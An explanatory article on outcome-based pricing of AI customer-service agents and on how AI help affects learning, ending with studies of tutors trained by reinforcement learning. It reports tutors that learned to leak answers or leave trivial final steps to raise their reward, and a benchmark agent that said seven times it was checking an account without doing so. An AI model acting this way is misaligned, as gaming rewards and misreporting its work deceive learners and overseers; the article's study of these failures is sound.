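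Some conversations that Fin hands off to an employee also cost $0.99. A buyer can write a procedure for Fin that ends with a planned handoff, for example after Fin has identified the customer and found the order. Craig Durr, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, says such preparation can turn a 15-minute job into a two-minute one. Charging for these handoffs makes sense because a vendor that earns nothing from them has little reason to prepare them well, but the buyer then pays for both Fin and the employee's time.

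A buyer can set Fin to collect information before an employee takes over. If a customer asks for a person and then goes silent without giving the information, Sher lists the conversation as resolved and billable, even though Sher also states that buyers never pay when a customer explicitly asks for a person.

### Three other definitions

Zendesk, HubSpot and Salesforce also sell AI agents by the resolution, but they don't sell the same thing:

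| | Price | Silence needed | What prevents a charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours on other help desks | A request for more help, even later in the same conversation |
| Zendesk | $1.50 in advance, $2.00 as you go | 72 hours | A request for more help, or a language model's finding that the problem remains |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours | A handoff that the customer sets off |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2.00 | 2 hours in messages, 10 minutes by voice | Negative final feedback, or a request for a person |

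Zendesk has the strictest test for whether a customer's silence counts as a resolution. After 72 hours of silence, it uses a language model to check whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If so, Zendesk records a "verified resolution", which counts against the buyer's allowance. Otherwise, it records a "contained resolution", which doesn't.

Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the resolution rate on the buyer's dashboard now includes both verified and contained conversations. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 200 are contained, the rate goes from 40% to 60% although nothing has changed for any customer. A manager who reports that rate to the board is using a weaker definition of resolution than the one on the invoice.

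HubSpot charges for a conversation only if its AI agent shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the conversation then counts as resolved unless the customer asks for a person or triggers a handoff rule within 72 hours. HubSpot still charges if an employee steps in unasked. Complaints made after HubSpot sets the status don't change it.

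In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Prasad Raje, who runs the product, explained to Martin how Salesforce decides which conversations to charge for. Salesforce charges $2 if a conversation has at least two turns, the customer's final feedback isn't explicitly negative, and the customer either finishes without going to a person or leaves explicitly positive feedback. When it launched the agent, Salesforce promised that buyers would pay nothing if a customer "walks away unhappy". But Raje said the company can't see why someone closes a tab, so buyers still pay $2 when an unhappy customer leaves after two turns without giving feedback or going to a person.

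The differences matter in ordinary cases, such as when a shopper asks where a refund is. The agent cites a help article and replies that refunds take five to seven business days. The shopper waits a week, receives nothing and writes again. Fin would reverse its charge if the shopper wrote in the same conversation, but its rule doesn't cover a new one. Salesforce would have counted a two-turn chat as resolved after two hours, and HubSpot would have done so after 72. In an email thread, HubSpot then reopens the conversation and charges again if the agent gives another answer that meets the definition, so the buyer could pay twice while the shopper still has no refund. Zendesk uses almost the same refund question to criticise rivals for counting conversations that end without solving anything.

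### The vendors' case

Older ways of charging for customer service create worse incentives in some respects. A call centre that charges $1 a minute earns $4 from a problem it fixes in four minutes and $20 from one it transfers between agents for twenty minutes. A software vendor that charges a fixed amount per employee, or "seat", earns more when the buyer needs a larger support team.

In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, explains how charging per seat can penalize a vendor whose product works well. If Fin succeeds, a buyer with 1,000 customer service employees might eventually need only 200. At a hypothetical $100 per seat per month, the vendor's monthly revenue would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. Charging per resolution removes that penalty, but it also moves risk from the buyer to the vendor,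 which still has to pay for computing when Fin fails. O'Reilly recalls that buyers in early 2023 hesitated to pay for something that might not work, and says the whole company now concentrates on raising the resolution rate.

Paying per resolution can lower the buyer's bill. Salesforce originally charged $2 for every conversation, whatever the result, and now offers an agent at $2 per resolution. If the agent resolves 70% of 1,000 conversations, the rate Salesforce reports for its own help site, the bill falls from $2,000 to $1,400. In April 2026 HubSpot went from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. At the 65% resolution rate it reports, 1,000 conversations now cost $325 instead of $1,000. Some buyers would be better off with these prices even if a fair number of the conversations counted as resolved were not.

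The argument is strongest where the vendor and the buyer can agree on what happened, as with password resets and order status requests, which TechTarget lists as suitable work. It is weaker where the vendor can raise the resolution rate without resolving more problems. Stripe's introduction to the interview states that buyers pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which would avoid this problem, but under Fin's own rules buyers also pay when the customer doesn't reply.

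### A bill for 1,000 conversations

This invented example shows how much it can matter when customers stop replying. Fin handles 1,000 conversations for a shop. Customers confirm a resolution in 300, stop replying after an answer in 350, and are transferred to an employee in 350. Of the customers who stopped replying, 210 got what they needed and 140 didn't. In the second column, the agent transfers fewer customers, and 100 people who would have reached an employee give up instead.

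| | At first | With 100 fewer handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 300 | 300 |
| Silent and helped | 210 | 210 |
| Silent and not helped | 140 | 240 |
| Passed to a person | 350 | 250 |
| Reported resolution rate | 65% | 75% |
| Bill at $0.99 | $643.50 | $742.50 |
| Customers the agent helped | 510 | 510 |
| Cost per customer helped | $1.26 | $1.46 |

The vendor earns another $99 even though the agent has helped no additional customers, and the 100 customers have lost the help an employee would have given them.

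The buyer may not object, even though it is paying more for less. If an employee costs $6 per conversation, the buyer saves $600 in staff time and is $501 better off that month. Its support manager can also report a higher resolution rate. The buyer loses money later, if at all, when some of those 100 people shop elsewhere. So the vendor and the buyer's support department can both benefit from a failure that neither has recorded.

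### Evidence of false resolutions

Buyers have complained that Zendesk counted conversations as resolved when they weren't. In a thread under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!*, a user asked in May 2024 why conversations counted as resolved when the customer had "just left" with the problem clearly unsolved. Another buyer in the thread checked 100 real tickets and reported that about 30% were not automatically resolved. If those tickets were a random sample, the true share for that buyer was probably between 21% and 39%. But the tickets may not have been chosen randomly, and one buyer's experience doesn't give a rate for the industry.

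A loose definition of a resolution probably explains the 30% figure. Under the Zendesk rules that took effect in August 2024, an automatic email suggesting a help article could count as a resolution if the customer opened the article and neither the customer nor the staff wrote again within 72 hours. The buyer pointed out that staff might take longer than that to reply in peak season. A shop could therefore pay for resolutions while its customers were still waiting for an answer. Another kind of automatic reply counted after 72 hours without any click, until Zendesk stopped charging for it in May 2026.

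According to these complaints, Zendesk's count of resolutions included problems that its agents hadn't solved. The complaints don't show how often buyers paid for such cases, or that any vendor made it harder to reach a person in order to bill more. The pricing rules give vendors an incentive to do so, but they aren't evidence that any vendor did. To look for this behaviour, a buyer could compare how often customers reached a person, and how often they came back with the same problem, in the months before and after HubSpot changed its price in April 2026. If handovers fell while repeat contacts rose, that would be a bad sign, though an update to the agent at the same time could also explain it.

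An agent can waste a customer's time without any financial motive. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which tests chat assistants on simulated users, describes a customer who has no receipt and wants to return boots bought nine months earlier. The agent, a model called Muse Glimmer 30B, had to look up the account and check the purchase before deciding. It said in seven consecutive replies that it was doing so but never issued the command, and the chat ended without a decision. The fault may be specific to the test, which required commands in an unusual text format. Still, if a real customer had left such a chat without complaining, Salesforce's published rule would seem to count it as resolved.

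Call centres have had a similar problem with human employees. Managers often set targets to keep down average handling time, which is the total time spent on calls divided by the number of calls. An employee who takes ten six-minute calls averages six minutes, but hanging up on two more callers after five seconds each lowers the average to about five. In one bank's call centre, researchers found a surprising number of calls that lasted under five seconds, presumably because employees had disconnected callers without serving them. The employees may have done this to get a rest rather than to meet a target. A hang-up leaves a five-second call in the records, where a manager can find it. A customer who gives up on a chat may leave nothing unusual there, and *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) notes that contact centre customers can also abandon the queue silently.

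### What the safeguards cost

A longer waiting period prevents more false charges because customers have more time to come back. Suppose that of the 140 people the agent failed to help, 40 get in touch again within a day, 20 on the third day and 80 never. If everyone who comes back uses the chat, a 24-hour wait prevents 40 false charges and a 72-hour wait prevents 60. The other 80 people are charged for however long the wait is. Waiting also delays the vendor's income and the buyer's information, and HubSpot warns that resolution rates for the current week lag for this reason.

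Cancelling the charge when a case reopens has the same effect without delaying the bill, but it works only if the vendor recognises that the case has reopened. A customer who gives up on the chat and phones the shop starts a new conversation in another system. To connect the two, the buyer has to match customers across channels and decide whether they are calling about the same problem, which takes work and means storing more personal data.

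Zendesk's language model can reject a bad answer even if the customer never returns. Suppose such a model accepts all the confirmed resolutions, 90% of the conversations with silent customers who got help and 30% of those with silent customers who didn't. The buyer then pays for 531 resolutions instead of 650, and only 42 of them are false. The vendor isn't paid for 21 real ones. The model checks only the text, so it can't detect whether a promised refund reached the customer's bank. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* describes this check as independent verification, but the model belongs to Zendesk, which earns more when the model accepts more resolutions.

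Customers know whether their problem was solved, but most don't answer surveys. Only 16.22% of the support chats studied in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) had a completed survey. At that rate, the 350 silent customers in the example would return about 57 surveys. Of the people who responded in the study, 68.1% gave four or five stars, but that is little evidence of what the large majority who didn't respond thought. A survey sent straight after the chat also comes too early to catch a refund that fails to arrive.

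The buyer could pay only for confirmed resolutions, as the Zendesk customer who checked 100 tickets proposed. The vendor in the example would then earn $297 and nothing for the 210 people it helped who left without confirming. It would have to charge about $2.15 per confirmation to keep its revenue the same. It would also have a reason to make the agent press every customer to confirm.

An independent audit is the most reliable of these safeguards, because an auditor can look beyond the conversation and check whether the shop issued the refund. If an auditor paid $30 an hour spends six minutes on each of 100 silent conversations, the audit costs $300. That is almost half the bill for 1,000 conversations, but less than 0.5% of the bill for 100,000. If the audit finds that 40% of silent customers got no help, the contract could take $138.60 off the bill in the example, which brings the price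 back to $0.99 per true resolution. With a sample of 100, the real share could easily be 30% or 50%, so the two sides would need to agree on how to treat the uncertainty.

Vendors have made such audits easier. Zendesk (2026) now lists the tickets behind each bill, and Salesforce offers transcripts in a dispute. The transcripts can prove that Salesforce applied its rule correctly, but the buyer may object to the rule itself. Mansfield, a consultant who advises software buyers, therefore recommends putting definitions, billing reports and remedies in the contract.

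A buyer can also weaken the link between resolutions and the vendor's revenue. Deloitte's *Accounting for Outcome-Based Pricing in an Agentic AI Software Product* describes contracts with a fixed fee that falls if performance drops below an agreed level. One more customer who leaves silently then earns the vendor nothing unless performance is near that level. The multitask model supports this approach when part of the job is hard to measure, but it gives the vendor less reason to improve an agent that already meets the target.

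### OpenAI's scorecard for business buyers

OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (17 July 2026) proposes a broader measure for companies that buy AI. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls it "useful intelligence per dollar". The buyer chooses a workflow, defines what "done" means and counts the tasks that meet a required standard of quality. It then divides the full cost, including employees' time, human review, retries and rework, by that number. To measure dependability, it also sorts results into those ready to use, those that needed correction and those that a person had to finish.

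OpenAI gains if buyers look at results instead of the price per token because its models are among the most expensive, as Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* points out. But the calculation can also favour a competitor, and executives told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them. More importantly, the buyer sets the quality standard in this calculation, whereas under Fin's pricing the vendor decides what counts as a resolution.

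The scorecard gives a much higher cost for the shop than $0.99. If 60 of the 140 unhelped customers phone the shop, at $6 a call, the agent's bill, the audit and the calls come to $1,303.50, or $2.56 for each of the 510 customers the agent helped. This excludes the 350 customers who went straight to a person. The cost is still less than half what an employee would cost.

But the result also depends on what the unhelped customers do next. If all 140 phone, the cost per success rises to about $3.50. If they all give up, it falls to $1.85, so the shop looks more efficient when unhelped customers give up. To correct this, the shop would have to count lost customers as a cost. If 60 phone and 80 give up, and the shop loses $50 of future profit from each of 20 who gave up, the cost per success is $4.52.

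## Students who finish the exercise without learning it

A shopper who gets a refund has what they came for, no matter who did the work, but schoolwork is meant to build a skill. A student who copies the answers to twenty fraction problems from a chatbot completes the assignment without learning to work with fractions. A task completion metric gives those answers the same score as answers the student worked out. Teachers can measure the difference with an exam that students take without help.

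### Gaming a tutoring program

Long before chatbots, students found ways to finish lessons without learning the material. Baker's *Gaming the System* dates the first report to 1973, when students took lessons on a teletype, a typewriter linked to a computer. By 2004, about 5% of American middle and high schools were teaching algebra or geometry with cognitive tutors. These programs choose exercises for each student, check the student's steps and offer hints in stages, the last of which gives the answer in some lessons.

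That year Baker, Corbett and colleagues, in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, introduced the term "gaming the system" for trying to get correct answers and advance by exploiting regularities in the software's feedback and help, without thinking about the material. A student might rapidly ask for hints until the program gives the answer, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until it accepts a number. Neither tactic breaks a rule, and the software works as its designers intended. The student who exploits it is also the one who loses out, whereas in coding and customer service a model or a vendor gained from apparent completion at somebody else's expense.

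Baker and colleagues studied 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during two lessons on scatterplots. An observer watched one student for 20 seconds, noted the first behaviour they saw, and moved on to the next student in a set order. Observers watched from the corner of the eye so that students wouldn't notice. Gaming took up only 3% of students' time, compared with 11% for off-topic conversation. But gaming had a correlation of −0.38 with scores on the test afterwards, while the correlation for conversation was −0.19 and not statistically significant. This may be because students who game a hard step never have to work it out, while those who chat still have to do it afterwards.

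Baker, Roll and colleagues' *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* reports that students who often gamed their tutoring software learned 38% less than students who never did, after adjustment for what they knew at the start. Only eight students gamed often. All eight had started with low scores, and their average rose from 8% to 44%. Another 24 students started just as low but never gamed, and their average rose from 7% to 68%. With so few students, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). However, Baker and colleagues found the link again among 102 students, this time using log files to detect gaming. They also found that some students gamed and still learned. Harmful gaming tended to happen on the hardest steps, and students who did it liked the tutor less than others did.

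Many cognitive tutors already let a student advance only after enough correct first attempts, which systematic guessing rarely produces, rather than after a set number of finished exercises. But a patient guesser could still get through, because a program eventually ran out of new problems and repeated old ones, and some teachers moved slow students on so that they wouldn't fall too far behind. Designers also removed the final hint or made students wait between hints. Baker and colleagues expected students to find new loopholes, and worried that such changes would obstruct the majority who used hints properly. Baker recalls that students who were told to stop gaming the program typically started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

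### A trial in a Turkish high school

A general chatbot gives students the answer on request, so they have no need to game it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested how this affects learning among nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

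The trial covered about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 and about 15% of a semester's mathematics. In each of four 90-minute sessions, the teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period:

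- *No AI.* Students had their notes and textbook.
- *GPT Base.* Students also had a chat window like ChatGPT's, which ran GPT-4. Its instructions contained the problem, and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully.
- *GPT Tutor.* Students had the same window and the same model, but its instructions told it to ask for the student's own work first, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. They also contained the correct answer and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

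An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reproduces GPT Tutor's instructions for a problem that asks for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. GPT Tutor had the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, but had to start by asking a stuck student what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. GPT Base would typically just solve the problem.

| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
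|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam score, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as without AI. A company that counted correct practice answers would call GPT Base a success, although the students who used it did worst on the exam.

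The same company would at least have preferred GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but only because GPT-4 was bad at mathematics. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answers to the 57 practice problems, ten times each, it was right 51% of the time. They estimated that on problems GPT Base always got right, it raised practice scores by 36 percentage points, compared with 34 for GPT Tutor. Current models make far fewer mistakes, so a company using a completion metric would no longer have much reason to choose the tutor that withholds answers. The estimated loss on the exam for those problems was 3.5 points and not statistically significant, so we can't tell from the trial how much harm an accurate version of GPT Base would do.

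Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. The most common message students sent it was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as its mistakes in reasoning, even though students should have been able to catch the arithmetic ones. This suggests that students copied its answers. If they had studied the faulty solutions, the mistakes in reasoning should also have lowered their scores on the matching exam problems, but there was no sign that they did. Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to copy.

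Asking students wouldn't have revealed the problem. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. An engagement metric would have been a better guide. It would have favoured GPT Tutor, which did no harm, because students sent it more messages and spent 13% more time with it. This hardly justifies going back to measuring time spent, since a tutor that gave needlessly long answers would also score well, but it is an exception to OpenAI's view that less time often means the product worked.

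### Solving fewer problems and skipping more

Getting answers on demand may also make people less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments of about a quarter of an hour each. Some participants worked on a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so typing "answer?" was enough. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The comparison group worked without AI throughout. Each pair of figures below gives the AI group first:

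| Final three problems | Solved | Skipped | Loss in solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% v 74% | 20% v 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% v 77% | 10% v 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% v 89% | 8% v 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were weak at fractions could meet that threshold with GPT-5's help. For the second experiment, they screened participants with a short test taken without AI, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

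How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so something else about them could explain the difference.

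Participants lost nothing by skipping, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The skip rate therefore measures how hard people try when little is at stake, and a student facing an exam might try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

### Programmers who had to explain their code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning at work. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to build two features with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that wrote correct code on request. Anthropic, where the study comes from, reports that participants knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

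The engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who didn't averaged 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing queries, and that difference could have been chance. The engineers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from fixing them.

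The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
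| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

A metric that rewarded finished work and speed would rank the first group highest. The groups are far too small to rank precisely, and the researchers don't claim that how people used the AI caused their scores. Still, the two people with the highest scores differed from the four who had the AI write everything mainly in asking follow-up questions once the code was done. If a product counted the task as complete when the code worked, its developers would have no reason to encourage those questions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents similarly improve programmers' productivity but harm their understanding.

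### Trials in which students learned more

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of mathematics practice with 274 participants. Those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. The hints were prepared in advance, so participants couldn't ask a chatbot to do the exercise for them.

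*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is a stronger challenge to the Turkish result because its students used ordinary chatbots. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half the sessions allowed AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students from those sessions scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Students with AI broke the rules more often on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest share of the gain.

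The results are compatible if the effect on learning depends on which effort the AI replaces. In the fraction experiments, GPT-5 did exactly what the test later required. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, and the test covered the facts and ideas they had read. In the multitask model's terms, producing the essay and understanding the topic competed for the same 35 minutes, so help with the essay left more time for understanding. Students could also have wasted that time. About half of the AI users mainly worked with the chatbot, for instance by asking for explanations, and they kept their gains on the test a week later. About a third mainly had it do the work, and their essays were better while they had AI but not when they wrote alone.

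### Wanting a result or wanting a skill

Many people who ask for an answer don't want to learn how to find it. Someone building a shelf who asks how much wood is left after cutting 1/3 of a metre from 5/6 of a metre would find it a nuisance if a chatbot replied with a question about common denominators. Calculators have already made some arithmetic less necessary. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) includes an economic model in which basic skill stays valuable because people need it to use and oversee AI, advanced expertise still pays well, and AI replaces much of the skill in between. If the model is right, some skills are no longer worth learning for people who would stop at the middle level.

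That argument is weaker for anyone who hopes to reach the advanced level, since they usually have to pass through the intermediate level first. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but which students need before they can learn algebra. The effect of delegating also depends on whether a person already has the skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes between experts who get worse without practice and novices who never become good. An experienced programmer who delegates a routine function probably loses little, but a trainee who does the same may miss the exercise that would have taught them to spot a bad function later.

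Since both would type the same words, the product has to find out things that the request doesn't contain:

- whether the person will have to do this without AI later, for example in an exam or when checking an AI's work;
- what they can already do;
- who set the task, and whether that person wanted the answer or the practice;
- what the person would have chosen before the deadline got close.

A school's homework app can assume most of this. A general chatbot could ask, or infer it from signs such as a numbered worksheet question, but it will sometimes guess wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that giving a learner the answer does four times as much harm as making somebody else sit through hints. Withholding the answer is then the better default when more than 20% of such requests come from learners (4s > 1 − s, where s is the learners' share). According to figures that Contractor and Reyes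 cite, college-age users send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and more than a quarter of those relate to learning. That is roughly one message in eight, which is below the threshold, so a chatbot that knew nothing else about a request should answer it, but should withhold the answer if it could see a worksheet.

The company can't tell from usage records whether it guessed well, because a student who copied every answer and one who needed only a quick check could leave similar logs. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that such records cover AI use on a large scale but mostly show people applying skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure new skills, but only in small groups.

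### Study modes

OpenAI lets users choose which kind of help they want. In July 2025 it added a study mode to ChatGPT, which asks guiding questions, checks understanding and works through problems step by step. OpenAI wanted students to "learn something — not just finish something", as quoted in Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Like GPT Tutor, study mode was the ordinary model with special instructions, which OpenAI wrote with teachers and other education experts. Anthropic offers similar modes, including one for its coding tool.

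Students choose study mode themselves, so ChatGPT doesn't have to guess whether they want it. But they can also turn it off, and according to Analytics Insight, neither parents nor schools could enforce its use at launch. An instructional designer quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* warned that students under deadline pressure might opt out. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an impulsive self overrides a planning one, would predict that a student who turns study mode on in September turns it off at midnight before an essay is due. If ChatGPT offered a lock, the student could prevent this by asking in advance to keep the mode on until the exam. But a lock that students couldn't undo would fail those who urgently need a result for some other reason.

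OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial of study mode with over 300 college students. A comparison group studied with Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher on the exam. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had shortened some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show that study mode is better than the default, which matters because Contractor and Reyes found gains from ordinary chatbots too.

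OpenAI wrote in *Introducing study mode* that it also planned to train this behaviour into its main models once it had learned what works best "through iteration and student feedback". That feedback may not be reliable, because the evidence is mixed on how well students judge the effect of AI on their learning. The Turkish students misjudged what they had learned, but the students with AI access in Contractor and Reyes' experiment estimated its effect on their scores fairly accurately. If OpenAI went by what students like, it could end up with a tutor that makes them feel well prepared whether or not they are.

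OpenAI has since begun developing its own tools for tracking how students' persistence, motivation and recall change over months, and is studying them with nearly 20,000 students in Estonia. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical about a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. Months of data could reveal harm that a single exam misses, such as the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues found. But the objection would be weaker if students also took an exam that OpenAI hadn't written, some weeks later and without ChatGPT.

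## Tutors trained or paid on what students learn

In the Turkish trial, an exam without laptops revealed a loss that the practice scores did not show. A tutor rewarded for results on such exams should gain little by giving answers away. Developers have tried training tutors with rewards based on what their students can do after the lesson. Some American school districts have made part of a vendor's pay depend on test results.

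### Practising on simulated students

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of lessons, many of them bad, so developers usually let a language model play the student. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 mathematics problems. Their simulated student, Llama-3.1-8B, could solve each of these alone at most 60% of the time. For each problem, training works like this:

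1. The tutor and the student hold eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns.
2. After each conversation, the student attempts the same problem several times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the success score, from 0 to 1.
3. AI judges check the conversation for unhelpful teaching and for answer leakage, which means giving away the solution or so much of it that no real work is left. If any judge objects, the reward falls by a fixed penalty, λ.
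4. The algorithm reinforces the tutor's replies in conversations that scored above the average of the eight.

The size of the penalty made a large difference:

| Training | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

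Without a penalty, training roughly tripled both the student's improvement and the leakage. Tutors trained with a low penalty also learned to leave the student almost nothing to do, for example by asking "2+3=?" as the last step of a hard problem.

A moderate penalty for leaking the answer can fail on the problems where teaching matters most. Suppose the penalty λ is 0.5 and students succeed 90% of the time after hearing the answer, so a tutor that leaks it scores 0.4 on average. Good hints score higher than that if they lead to success 60% of the time, but on a harder problem where they work only 20% of the time, leaking scores higher. A penalty above 1 outweighs any success score, so it removes this incentive as long as the judges catch every leak.

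The student's success rate rose less with the highest penalty, but this doesn't show that it learned less, since some of the earlier success came from copying. A tutor can also withhold too much. LearnLM 2.0, a Google model built for teaching, leaked the answer in 0.9% of conversations but raised the success rate by only 4.3 points.

### Hiding the tutor's words before the test

The success score above is a task completion metric, because the student only has to finish the problem it has just discussed. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, replaced it with something closer to an exam. The simulated student first attempts a variant of the problem, such as one with different numbers, 16 times. The tutor then teaches the original problem. Before the student tries the variant another 16 times, the program replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder, so the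 student can use only its own notes from the conversation.

The reward is the normalised learning gain, which divides the improvement by the room there was for improvement:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A student who goes from 0.2 to 0.6 has a gain of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. One who goes from 0.8 to 0.9 has a gain of 0.1/0.2, which is also 0.5. Both students now fail half as often as before. The formula gives a tutor as much reason to help strong students as weak ones, but it also magnifies the effect of luck for students who start with high scores. One extra correct answer out of 16 adds 0.08 to the gain of a student who started at 0.2, and 0.31 for one who started at 0.8.

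When a student gets worse, Macina and colleagues use the plain difference instead, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 scores only −0.1. A useless tutor whose student scores 0.9 half the time and 0.7 the other half would average a gain of 0.2. They drop problems with extreme success rates, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it.

A conversation earns this reward only if it meets two conditions. Everything the tutor states must be correct, and the tutor must not hand over the solution. If an AI judge finds that either condition fails, the tutor receives a fixed penalty however much the student improved. To see which parts of the method mattered, Macina and colleagues trained a small tutor several times, leaving out one part each time:

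| Version | Learning gain | Conversations in which the tutor hands over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Final test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% |

Another version left the tutor's words visible, but too many of its conversations broke off for its leakage rate to be reliable. The researchers trained each version only once, so small differences may be luck.

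The gain was almost the same in all these versions, even though leakage doubled without the two conditions. With the tutor's words hidden, telling the student the answer no longer raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either, so training does nothing to remove the habit. A simulated student can also copy the tutor's solution into its notes and keep it for the test. A target based on learning therefore still needed an explicit rule against leakage.

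The full method had mixed results in larger tutors. One with 14 billion parameters gave away the solution in 32% of conversations after training, down from 98%. The largest, with 27 billion, stayed at 9%, while its simulated learning gain rose from 0.22 to 0.29. On a set of lessons that human teachers had given to simulated students, an independent scoring model rated this tutor's replies above the teachers' in 89% of cases, up from 82% before training, but on another set the figure fell from 84% to 82%. Macina and colleagues consider the simulated gain a poor way to rank tutors, since some that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations still achieved gains of 0.13 or 0.14.

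Training also changed how the largest tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its teaching moves, though nobody had told it to make them, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. But it stopped asking the student to work independently. Human teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students can manage alone, and the benefit appears over many problems. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so training never rewarded the tutor for doing this. The multitask model predicts this kind of loss when a reward leaves out part of the job.

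### Real students

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors built on language models. Only ten measured learning in people, and one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material, though many of the 88 never set out to measure learning. Fourteen used simulated students, which may feign confusion, reveal knowledge they shouldn't have, or respond to hints in ways that real students don't. A simulated student like Llama also doesn't learn in the ordinary sense, because its weights never change, so it can't remember a lesson the next day or forget it later.

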